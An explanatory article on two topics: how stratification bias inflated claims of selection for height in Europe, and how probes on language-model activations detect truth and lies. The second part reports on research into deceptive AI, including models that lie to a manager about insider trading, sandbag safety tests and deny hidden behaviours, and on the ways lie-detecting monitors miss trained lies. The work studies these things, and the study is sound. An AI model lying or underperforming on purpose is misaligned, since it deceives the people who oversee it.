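Geneticists can estimate from DNA how tall a person is likely to be. In the 2010s, several teams applied these estimates to whole populations and concluded that natural selection had made northern Europeans genetically taller than southern ones. In 2019, two studies traced most of the evidence to small errors in the estimates. This dispute has a fairly clear answer, unlike those over the Porto skeletons and the Dikika bones, because researchers could repeat the measurement with a better reference set.

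### How a height score works

People's DNA differs at millions of places, usually by a single letter. Everyone has two copies of almost every stretch of DNA, and so carries zero, one or two copies of any variant. To find the variants that affect height, researchers conduct a genome-wide association study. They collect DNA and heights from a very large number of people and check, one variant at a time, whether people with more copies are taller. The effects are tiny, on the order of 1 or 2 mm per variant according to Cox, Ruff and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic contributions to variation in human stature in prehistoric Europe*. A polygenic score adds them up:

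score = (effect of variant 1 × copies of variant 1) + (effect of variant 2 × copies of variant 2) + …

Someone with two copies of a variant worth 2 mm and one copy of a variant worth −1 mm scores 3 mm on those two variants. To score a population, researchers use how common each variant is instead of a count of copies.

Such scores work fairly well on people like those in the association study. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* (2023) tested a score of 3,198 variants on 158,951 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British residents. The score accounted for 31.6% of the variance in height, and people who scored one standard deviation higher were 5.19 cm taller on average.

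A height score gives a number instead of sorting people into categories, but it can go wrong in the same ways as a classifier. The people in the association study are the reference set. The score should measure genetic height, the part of a person's height that comes from their genes. Northern Europeans may score higher because they carry more height-raising variants (a real difference) or because the same genetic height gets a higher score in the north (a measurement shift). The share of variance explained within one population cannot distinguish the two because, like the AUROC, it stays the same if everyone's score there is 5 cm too high.

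### A gradient from south to north

From 2012 onwards, a series of studies reported that average height scores rise from southern to northern Europe. Genetic variants become more or less common by chance over the generations, a process called drift. Because drift doesn't depend on what a variant does, it should make some height-raising variants more common in the north and others less common. The studies found that far more had shifted in the same direction than drift would predict, and concluded that selection was responsible. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019) note in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* that most of these studies reported P-values below 0.00001, some far below.

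Nearly all of them relied on effects from GIANT, a consortium that pooled 79 association studies with 253,288 people of European ancestry. Three teams seemed to confirm the gradient with other data. One re-estimated the effects of GIANT's top variants in 1,761 groups of siblings from the Framingham Heart Study and got results consistent with GIANT's. Another re-estimated effects in 6,307 people of Sardinian ancestry and found that Sardinians scored lower than other Europeans. The third used about 17,500 pairs of siblings both to choose the variants and to estimate their effects, and found the gradient again.

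### How small biases add up

Geneticists already knew that an association study can give misleading results if ancestry and environment vary together among its participants, a problem they call population stratification.

Suppose northerners are 2 cm taller than southerners, purely because they eat better as children. Half the people in an association study come from each region. One variant has no effect on height but is slightly more common in the north, with an average of 1.04 copies per person compared with 0.96 in the south. People with more copies are a little more likely to be northerners, so they are a little taller on average. If the researchers ignore ancestry, they will estimate that each copy adds about 0.8 mm. For a variant that is more common in the south by the same amount, they will estimate about −0.8 mm.

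The researchers then use these effects to compare the two regions. The average northerner has 0.08 more copies of the first variant, which raises the northern score by 0.8 × 0.08, or 0.064 mm. The average northerner also has 0.08 fewer copies of the second variant, and because its effect is negative, this adds another 0.064 mm. With 1,000 such variants, the genetic difference in the scores reaches 6.4 cm in favor of northerners. The true genetic difference is zero, and the total difference in height is only 2 cm. The score is too large because the researchers estimated each variant separately and so counted the same 2 cm many times. If errors of the same size had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically leave a difference of about 2 mm.

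Real association studies correct for ancestry, usually by adjusting for the main directions in which their participants' DNA varies. But a correction that removed 90% of the bias in this example would still leave northerners' predicted heights 6.4 mm too high. Each variant's false effect would be 0.08 mm, which is very hard to notice beside real effects of 1 or 2 mm.

A random held-out split would not reveal the problem either. The northerners in the test set would also have eaten better, so the false effects would make predictions of their height more accurate.

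Comparing siblings avoids this problem. Each child receives one of a parent's two copies at random, so siblings differ in their variants but have the same ancestry and usually a similar upbringing. In the example, the sibling with the extra copy would be no taller on average, so the estimated effect would be close to zero. Sibling estimates are less precise, because far fewer people have a sibling in the study. They can also have their own biases. Selection against extreme heights causes one, but *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* (2024) calculates that it would lower the estimated effects for height by only about 0.2%.

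### The same populations with different weights

UK Biobank gave researchers a large reference set of people with much more similar ancestry. Berg and colleagues calculated average scores for populations across Europe, using the variant most strongly associated with height in each of about 1,700 sections of the genome and weighting it by its estimated effect. Scores rose steeply towards the north when the weights came from GIANT. This gradient disappeared with each of four sets of weights from UK Biobank, including one estimated from siblings.

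Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, reached much the same result, although some of them had worked on the earlier studies. They measured how much the scores of 19 European populations differed, on a scale where drift alone would give about 18. The figure was 1,100 with GIANT weights and 64 with UK Biobank weights when they included many weakly associated variants, and 48 and 33 respectively when they used only the most strongly associated ones. They found no evidence for anything beyond drift when they used UK Biobank sibling weights.

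Yet the two sets of weights are very similar. Sohail and colleagues put the genetic correlation between the two height studies at 0.94, where 1 would mean that both studies had found the same genetic basis for height. Berg and colleagues compared the weights for 1,652 variants and found that GIANT tended to give higher values than the other study to variants that are more common in Britain than in Tuscany. This explained only 6% of the variation in the differences, but it was a consistent bias in one direction, like the errors in the invented example.

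A disagreement between two sets of weights doesn't by itself show which set is wrong. When Berg and colleagues left out UK Biobank's correction for ancestry and used only people of British ancestry, the gradient did not return, which suggests that the correction had not removed a real gradient. Sohail and colleagues also reproduced the fault on purpose by estimating weights from UK Biobank participants of all ancestries without any correction. Those weights showed the same kind of bias as GIANT's.

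GIANT was more vulnerable because its participants were more varied and each of its 79 studies had corrected for ancestry separately, and some of those studies were probably too small to detect subtle differences in ancestry. UK Biobank is also imperfect. Weak signs of selection returned when Berg and colleagues used weights from all its participants of European ancestry and applied a widely accepted correction.

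### The sibling study that agreed

The gradient from the study of 17,500 sibling pairs remained a puzzle, because the study's weights should have been immune to stratification. Berg and colleagues found that these weights were also biased towards northern variants. At each place in the genome, one version is older and the other arose by mutation. The team also noticed that, in the sibling weights, the older version appeared to raise height at 1,201 of 1,642 places (73%), an imbalance that no other set of weights showed.

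The sibling design was sound, but in November 2018, while both papers were in revision, the sibling study's team confirmed that a software bug had let stratification into its released weights. In the corrected weights, the older version raised height at 851 of 1,699 places (50%), and the gradient was gone.

The Framingham and Sardinian studies had a different weakness because they started from variants that GIANT had picked. GIANT was more likely to pick a variant if the bias added to its true effect, which happens when the height-raising version is more common in the north. The selected variants can therefore favour northerners even if a later study estimates their effects perfectly.

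The singleton density score had seemed to provide further, independent evidence of selection on height. It detects selection within one country over roughly the last 2,000 years by measuring how far each variant lies from the nearest mutation found in only one person in the sample. When a variant has recently become common, its carriers have inherited it from a recent ancestor, so few new mutations have had time to appear near it. In Britain, height-raising variants seemed to have become more common. With GIANT data, the correlation between this score and the strength of a variant's association with height was weak but unmistakable (0.078). With UK Biobank data, Sohail and colleagues found that it was close to zero. They point out that southern Europeans have more genetic diversity, and so more of these rare mutations. The density score therefore also varies from south to north and is subject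 to the same confound as the other evidence.

### Scores and skeletons

Researchers can calculate height scores from the DNA of people who died thousands of years ago. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) used GIANT's results and found a "dramatic decrease" in genetic height when farming began, and high scores for herders from the Eurasian steppe. When Sohail and colleagues used UK Biobank weights instead, the differences between ancient groups shrank greatly.

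Cox and colleagues explain that stratification among living people can distort ancient people's height scores. Descendants of the steppe herders moved into Europe in the Bronze Age, and northern Europeans now have more of this ancestry than southern Europeans. Suppose northerners are taller today for environmental reasons alone. In an association study that doesn't fully correct for ancestry, variants from the steppe will seem to raise height. The herders will then appear genetically tall only because they are more closely related to modern northerners.

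Heights estimated from skeletons offer a partial check on the genetic scores, because they do not depend on the weights. Cox and colleagues calculated scores for 1,071 ancient people, using UK Biobank weights and then weights from about 17,000 sibling pairs. They compared the scores with heights estimated from 1,159 skeletons. Only 12 people were in both groups, so they compared averages for each period.

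Genetic height scores and skeletal height changed in the same direction in both periods. People who lived from 25,000 years ago through the time of the first farmers scored 0.47 standard deviations lower than earlier hunter-gatherers, and their skeletons were 9.6 cm shorter. From the Copper Age on, scores rose by 0.40 standard deviations and skeletal height by 1.8 cm. Scores calculated with the sibling weights showed a very similar pattern.

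This is limited support, because a score that had nothing to do with height would match the direction of both changes one time in four. The sizes of the changes also don't match. The two changes in the score were about equal, but one change in the skeletons was five times the other. Cox and colleagues say they cannot estimate how much of the change in height was genetic.

The two measures disagreed in other respects. In one of the best-fitting models, scores kept rising after the arrival of metalworking, while skeletons became shorter by about 0.75 cm per thousand years. In the same period, skeletons were taller further north. Scores were also higher further north with the ordinary UK Biobank weights (P = 0.006), but not with the sibling weights (P = 0.56). The sibling weights are less precise, so they might have missed a real gradient, but stratification would produce the same pattern.

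Skeletons can't fully settle such cases, because they provide labels for actual height, while the score is supposed to measure genetic height. Better food can make people taller without changing their genes. Cox and colleagues therefore suggest using the score as a baseline and attributing departures from it to the environment. This works only if the score means the same thing in every period, because a measurement shift would look just like a change in diet.

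### Predicting one person's height

A stricter test uses people whose DNA and bones have both survived. Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence*, assembled data on 659 such people from across western Eurasia and used thigh bone length as a measure of height. Scores with weights from modern Europeans and East Asians explained up to 10% of the variance, compared with 31.6% in UK Biobank. The score is therefore still informative for people separated from the reference set by thousands of years, but much less so.

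Neither figure is high enough to predict one person's height precisely. The standard deviation of height among British men in UK Biobank is 6.7 cm, which is the typical error from guessing the average every time. A score that explains 31.6% of the variance reduces this error to 5.5 cm, and one that explains 10% reduces it to 6.4 cm.

Scores generally become less accurate as people become less closely related to the reference set. But some of the drop from 31.6% to 10% probably comes from the poor state of ancient DNA. Laboratories often recover only one of a person's two copies at a given place in the genome, and nothing at many other places. Cox and colleagues filled in the missing places with the average. The DNA of Vittrup Man, a migrant who died in Neolithic Denmark, was too incomplete for a meaningful score. *Vittrup Man* (2024) instead reports the scores of another man of similar date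 and ancestry, and warns that even these allow inferences only with "large reservations", because of the second man's distance from modern Britons.

A variant's effect can also change. Micó Pérez and colleagues found that the variant that lets adults digest milk was associated with an extra 0.20 standard deviations of height in ancient people, which would be about 1.3 cm among modern British men, but has no association with height today. This is a measurement shift even if the modern weights are perfectly accurate, because the variant's weight would be about zero and the score would miss its effect on ancient people.

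The study also found that early farmers were only modestly shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, at least partly for genetic reasons. The dramatic fall reported in 2017 now seems to have exaggerated a small difference.

### What remains of selection for height

The largest study of ancient DNA so far, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), analysed 15,836 ancient people. It found no clear trend in genetic height beyond what migration and mixture would produce. A simple regression of height scores on date gave very strong evidence of change, with a P-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹. When the team accounted for how closely each person was related to every other, the P-value for date rose to 0.21.

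The method found strong evidence of selection on other traits, including selection for lighter skin and against variants that go with more body fat today. The team repeated the tests for dozens of traits with weights from East Asians, whose population structure is unrelated to that of ancient Europe, or with weights from families. The results generally correlated well with the originals. But the method tests for selection in a constant direction, so it could have missed selection for height that was brief or later reversed.

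Northern Europeans may still be genetically taller than southern Europeans because migrants from the steppe carried more height-raising variants and more of them settled in the north. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (2024) attributes the height difference to different amounts of steppe ancestry "rather than selection". This explanation is plausible, but it relies on height scores for steppe ancestry, the scores that stratification would inflate.

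Selection could also have made the steppe herders tall before they reached Europe. Cox and colleagues found some evidence of this, even with sibling weights. But when they simulated association studies without selection, 11 of 200 produced a stronger signal than the real data, and they left the question unresolved.

The best surviving evidence of selection comes from within Britain. Sohail and colleagues found that the variants most strongly associated with height showed signs of a recent increase there, even when effects were estimated from siblings, and that differences between northern and southern Europe did not explain this signal. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) repeated the singleton density test with a larger set of family data. The correlation was 0.022 with ordinary estimates and 0.012 (95% confidence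 interval 0.003 to 0.020) with sibling estimates.

That supports weak selection for height in Britain over roughly the last 2,000 years. It is compatible with the lack of a trend across western Eurasia over a much longer period, but it is not evidence that selection made northern Europeans taller than southern ones.

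## Probes for whether a language model takes a statement to be true

Since 2022, researchers have trained probes that separate true sentences from false ones using only a language model's activations. They hope to learn what a model takes to be true even when its answers are untrustworthy. Such a probe might also expose lies, but *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can mislead people without stating anything false.

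A successful probe could mean that the activations contain information about truth, that the model uses this information when it answers, or that the probe will also detect truth in sentences unlike those it was trained on. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### From sentences to a direction

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model used in several of these studies, has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers per token.

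To build a probe, researchers give the model sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and record its activations at the last token in one layer. They usually choose the last token because only its activations can reflect the whole sentence. They label each sentence by whether it is true, but they want to know whether the model takes it to be true. They therefore use simple facts that the model has almost certainly learned, so the labels should match what the model takes to be true.

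The simplest probe uses the difference in means. Let x be the list of numbers for a sentence, m the average list for all the sentences, μ₁ the average for the true ones and μ₀ the average for the false ones. Then

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

score = θ · (x − m)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The probe classifies a sentence as true if its score is positive. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for true sentences and (2, 2) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 1) and, with equal numbers of true and false sentences, m is (3, 2.5). A new sentence at (4, 2) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5), or 1.5, so the probe classifies it as true.

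Logistic regression, the other common method, looks for a list of weights w in the formula

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (x − m)))

A computer adjusts w to make the average of −log(probability given to the correct label) as small as possible, which penalises confident mistakes most.

The two methods can find different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* that if the direction for another feature overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression learns weights that tilt away from the overlap. This can improve classification of the reference set, but the weights then no longer point along the truth direction.

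### The first truth probes

Burns and colleagues introduced a method in 2022 that needs almost no labels. It uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and looks for a probe whose two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reports that the probe was often more than 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers. On GPT-J, the only model in the test with the same basic design as today's chatbots, its accuracy was 62%.

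Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labels instead. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements, then trained small neural networks on the activations for five topics at a time and tested them on the sixth. Leaving out a whole topic is a much stricter test than a random split, and the probes still did well. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, accuracy on the omitted topic ranged from 69% to 88% across the six.

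Marks and Tegmark found even better transfer in the LLaMA-2 models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. To check whether the probes were merely detecting probable text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on text that was neither true nor false but ended in a likely or an unlikely word. On datasets where true sentences tended to be improbable, these probes did worse than guessing, so probability alone could not explain the success of the truth probes.

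### Sentences with "not"

Almost all of Azaria and Mitchell's statements were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested probes from three late layers of LLaMA 30B. About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
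|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |

For the last column, the training data included the affirmative versions of the test sentences as well as 550 negated statements about companies. The probes still did little better than guessing.

The label-free method failed in a different way. Its probes had usually learned to detect the word "not", so their accuracy on pairs of plain and negated sentences was 50% to 57%. In the last layer, they gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. These add up to about 1, as the method requires, but don't depend on whether the sentences are true. Many other properties would also meet this requirement. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed always adds up to 1 with the probability that it is not both.

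A probe that detected nothing relevant would score about 50%, so the probes that scored 37% were probably detecting something that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it is close association between the things a sentence mentions. Paris and France are as closely associated in the false sentence "Paris is not in France" as in the true sentence "Paris is in France". Association correlated with truth in every topic of the reference set, so omitting one topic at a time could not reveal this confound.

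### A second direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that the activations contain a truth direction that works for both kinds of sentence, G, and another that reverses for negations, P. They approximate a sentence's activations as

x ≈ m + tG + tsP

Here m is the average for the topic, t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. True and false sentences therefore differ by 2(G + P) when they are plain and by 2(G − P) when they are negated.

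The failure on negations follows from this. A difference-in-means probe trained on plain sentences points along G + P. On negated sentences, the gap between its average scores for true and false is proportional to

(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If G is longer than P, the probe still works, though less well. If they are equally long, it does no better than guessing, and if P is longer, it gets the order backwards.

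Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in Llama 3 8B from plain and negated sentences together. G separated true from false sentences with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of training, their probe was 94% accurate, and ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture was 95% accurate. Adding negated sentences to the reference set therefore seems to have mattered more than the new method, although the method did better on sentences with "and" or "or".

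Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. In layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers G dominated. Probes trained on plain sentences about cities behaved much as the formula predicts. In layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negations was close to 0, meaning that nearly every false sentence scored higher than nearly every true one, and in the middle layers they transferred well. These results don't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, though they also used an older model and probes that were not linear.

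Negation can change a probe's output while the information remains in the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training new probes on altered sentences instead of applying old ones. If a new probe succeeds where an old one failed, the information is still there and the old probe was using the wrong direction. Negation hardly affected the AUROC of new probes of Azaria and Mitchell's kind. Typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish did lower it, so in those cases the information had become weaker, or at least harder to extract. Some of the loss could come from errors in the machine translation.

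Training on negations removes one confound but leaves others. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe that detects "true and easily verified online" or "true or asserted in textbooks" would pass most tests anyone could devise, because researchers can label only sentences whose truth they know. The probe would be most useful on sentences whose truth nobody knows, where these properties could differ from truth.

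### Questions that are harder than the training set

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, imitated that situation by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. On Bob's addition problems, for instance, the models were trained to give the true sum with its first digit raised by one. Mallen and Belrose trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

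The best method, difference in means, had an average AUROC of 0.72. The models' own answers scored 0.59 in Bob's prompts and 0.80 on equally hard questions in Alice's, so the probes closed more than half of that gap. Results ranged from 0.54 on one kind of arithmetic to 0.91 on science questions. On one dataset, the models' answers scored 0.86 for both Bob and Alice, while the probe scored 0.72. Someone who didn't know which answers to distrust could therefore lose accuracy by switching to the probe.

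These models were also a favourable case because the training made only small changes to models that could already answer correctly. If a model answers incorrectly because its training texts were wrong, its activations may not contain the correct answer.

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a comparison posted online in 2024, trained about 1,500 probes on Llama 2 13B, using eight methods and 18 datasets. Of the probes from the middle and later layers, 36% kept more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because the threshold depends on how accurate the best probe is. If the best probe is 90% accurate, the threshold is 72%, but if it is 65% accurate, the threshold is 52%, barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. A reader raised a similar objection, and the author replied that the figures for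 the best probes had looked sensible but did not publish them.

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reports a more pessimistic result. The team tested models that judge which of two responses better follows an instruction, rather than whether a statement is true, but the problem of transfer is the same. A model trained to judge answers about Python programming was 84% accurate on questions about American history. Yet on 6 of the 15 most difficult changes of task, even methods that used the model's internal representations performed close to chance or worse. The models tended to prefer responses that resembled ordinary internet text, which worked until the team wrote prompts in which the correct response was the less natural one. Because these 15 changes were chosen for difficulty, 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how often transfer fails in general.

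### What newer studies add

Poulis and colleagues tested probes on tasks of increasing difficulty about the same cities. Probes trained on simple statements transferred well to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and". They did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about truth that the first probe missed. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the first probe's low score.

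Poulis and colleagues also found that the truth direction depended on wording. When they put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. In some layers, probes trained on the statements alone lost much of their accuracy when the team added the question.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the other four. They failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on a narrow reference set can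 find a specific one.

A measure of similarity between two probes also predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The measure is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explains why transfer succeeds or fails, but one of the probes must be trained on labelled cases of the same kind as the test data, so someone without such labels can't use it to decide whether to trust a probe.

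All these probes also classify every statement as either true or false, although a model may have no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two categories.

It is hard to say how well these results apply to the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable than any tested. Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better in larger models. But when Haller and colleagues changed the wording of sentences, AUROC fell fastest in the largest model they tested.

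### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself, using activations that merely identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control:

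| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was as accurate as the linear probe on the real task, but it learned arbitrary labels almost as easily as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model than the linear probe's accuracy is.

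*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. Researchers can instead design a control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. When the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, the average AUROC fell by 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so the original probes had detected more than position.

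A control task rules out only the shortcut it was built to test, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in describing high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. The probes that failed on negations had transferred to new topics, so they had not simply memorised words. They might well have passed Hewitt and Liang's test while tracking association instead of truth.

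### Changing the activations

Neither accuracy nor selectivity can establish that a model uses the information a probe finds. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are good and depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them.

A causal intervention tests for use by changing the activations and observing the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models statements about Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:". While the model processed a false statement, they added the probe's direction to its activations, scaled to turn the average false statement into the average true one. They then measured D, the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE":

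effect = (D for altered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the change made no difference. An effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements as true with the same confidence as true statements.

In the 13B model, a difference-in-means direction learned from plain sentences about cities had an effect of 0.77 on the answer, compared with 0.13 for the one from logistic regression. Yet the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their directions influence the answer, although in the 70B model the effects were almost the same (0.58 and 0.55).

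An intervention doesn't prove that the direction represents truth. The difference-in-means direction learned from likely and unlikely words had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model, although it was a poor guide to truth on many datasets. In the Spanish statements, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, so raising either one could have made the model answer "TRUE". Repeating the intervention on negated statements, where the correlation is reversed, would help to distinguish them.

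The direction that tracks truth most generally may also have little effect on the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones usually rose slightly. Shifting them along the general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction could still be useful for monitoring, which only requires that the probe's output track the truth. But if the model doesn't use that direction, further training could change it and break the probe without visibly changing the answers, so the failure could go unnoticed.

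## Probes for whether a language model is lying

A false answer from a language model may be a lie or an honest mistake. Most researchers who build lie detectors for models count a statement as a lie if the model takes it to be false. To label a lie, they therefore have to establish what the model takes to be true when it answers. This is much harder than labelling simple statements as true or false, and researchers disagree about whether anyone has done it reliably.

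### A probe built from pairs of instructions

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, the starting point for many later studies. They used logistic regression to train a probe on activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the probe's reference set consists of pairs in which the model's response is the same true fact but the instruction before it differs. One instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive".

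The training uses only the first part of each fact, such as "The blue whale is the", which could still continue truthfully or falsely. It excludes activations for the instruction, because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would reveal the category. The probe therefore has to rely on a difference in how the model processes identical words under the two instructions. The team hoped this difference would represent an intention to deceive.

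The test scenarios were very unlike these fragments. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its manager asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes a further set of role-play scenarios. Each gives the model a character with a reason to lie about something, then asks a question about it. The probe transferred well from the unfinished factual statements, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 across the tests.

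### Setting the cut-off on ordinary chat

The team set the cut-off for flagging a response as deceptive so that the probe would flag 1% of the responses in Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and responses. This requires no labelled lies, only the assumption that ordinary responses are honest. In the main result, the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at this cut-off.

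Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The probe scores every token, and a response's score is the average over its tokens. The cut-off should therefore be the average that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed. Instead, the code pooled the tokens from all the responses and set the cut-off at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the cut-off, the detection rate on the role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

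The correction must have raised the cut-off, which is surprising, because the scores of single tokens usually vary more than averages. Short responses may be the reason. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each, with no token scoring above 3, and the other two have a single token each, scoring 5 and 6. To flag one response in a hundred, the cut-off must lie between 5 and 6. But the two short responses contribute only two of the nearly 20,000 pooled tokens, so a cut-off set on the pooled tokens is at most 3 and flags both responses.

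The discrepancy didn't affect the probe's AUROC. The probe did detect 96% of those lies, but at a cut-off that flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the cut-off was unstable, and that a small change, such as using another layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

When false alarms must be rare, a small change in the permitted false-alarm rate can greatly change a probe's detection rate, even if its AUROC is very high. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification at a cut-off that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a cut-off that flagged 1%.

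Ordinary chat probably doesn't represent honest answers in other settings well either. Natarajan and colleagues found that the 2025 probe's method flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, so a false-alarm rate of 1% on Alpaca is weak evidence about the rate on fiction.

### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues next tested detectors on lies with different origins. To study prompted lies, they asked 31 open models trivia questions under 128 system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. The models had from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Half of the prompts encouraged honesty, and the others induced lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, which suggests that it knew the answer.

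The trained lies come from 13 models with hidden behaviours, made from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some invent academic citations, and some deliberately do badly on maths questions in English. Others act on a belief about the user's gender. One of these translates "I was very pleased with the trip" into French with the feminine form of "pleased", but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Each model was trained on transcripts in which a system prompt had produced the behaviour, with the prompt removed.

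They compared the 2025 probe with a new one based on a follow-up question. After the model answers, someone asks "did you lie in the last message?", and the probe classifies the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". The training examples include lies that the model then confessed and lies that it denied, so the probe cannot tell from the word "no" alone whether the model lied. A third detector uses no activations. It relies on patterns in the probabilities the model gives to its answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. They trained each detector separately for every model, including the 13, so they did not have to apply an old probe to altered activations.

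Detection of prompted lies tended to improve with the model's general capability, but all three detectors did much worse on trained lies. The balanced accuracies below are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
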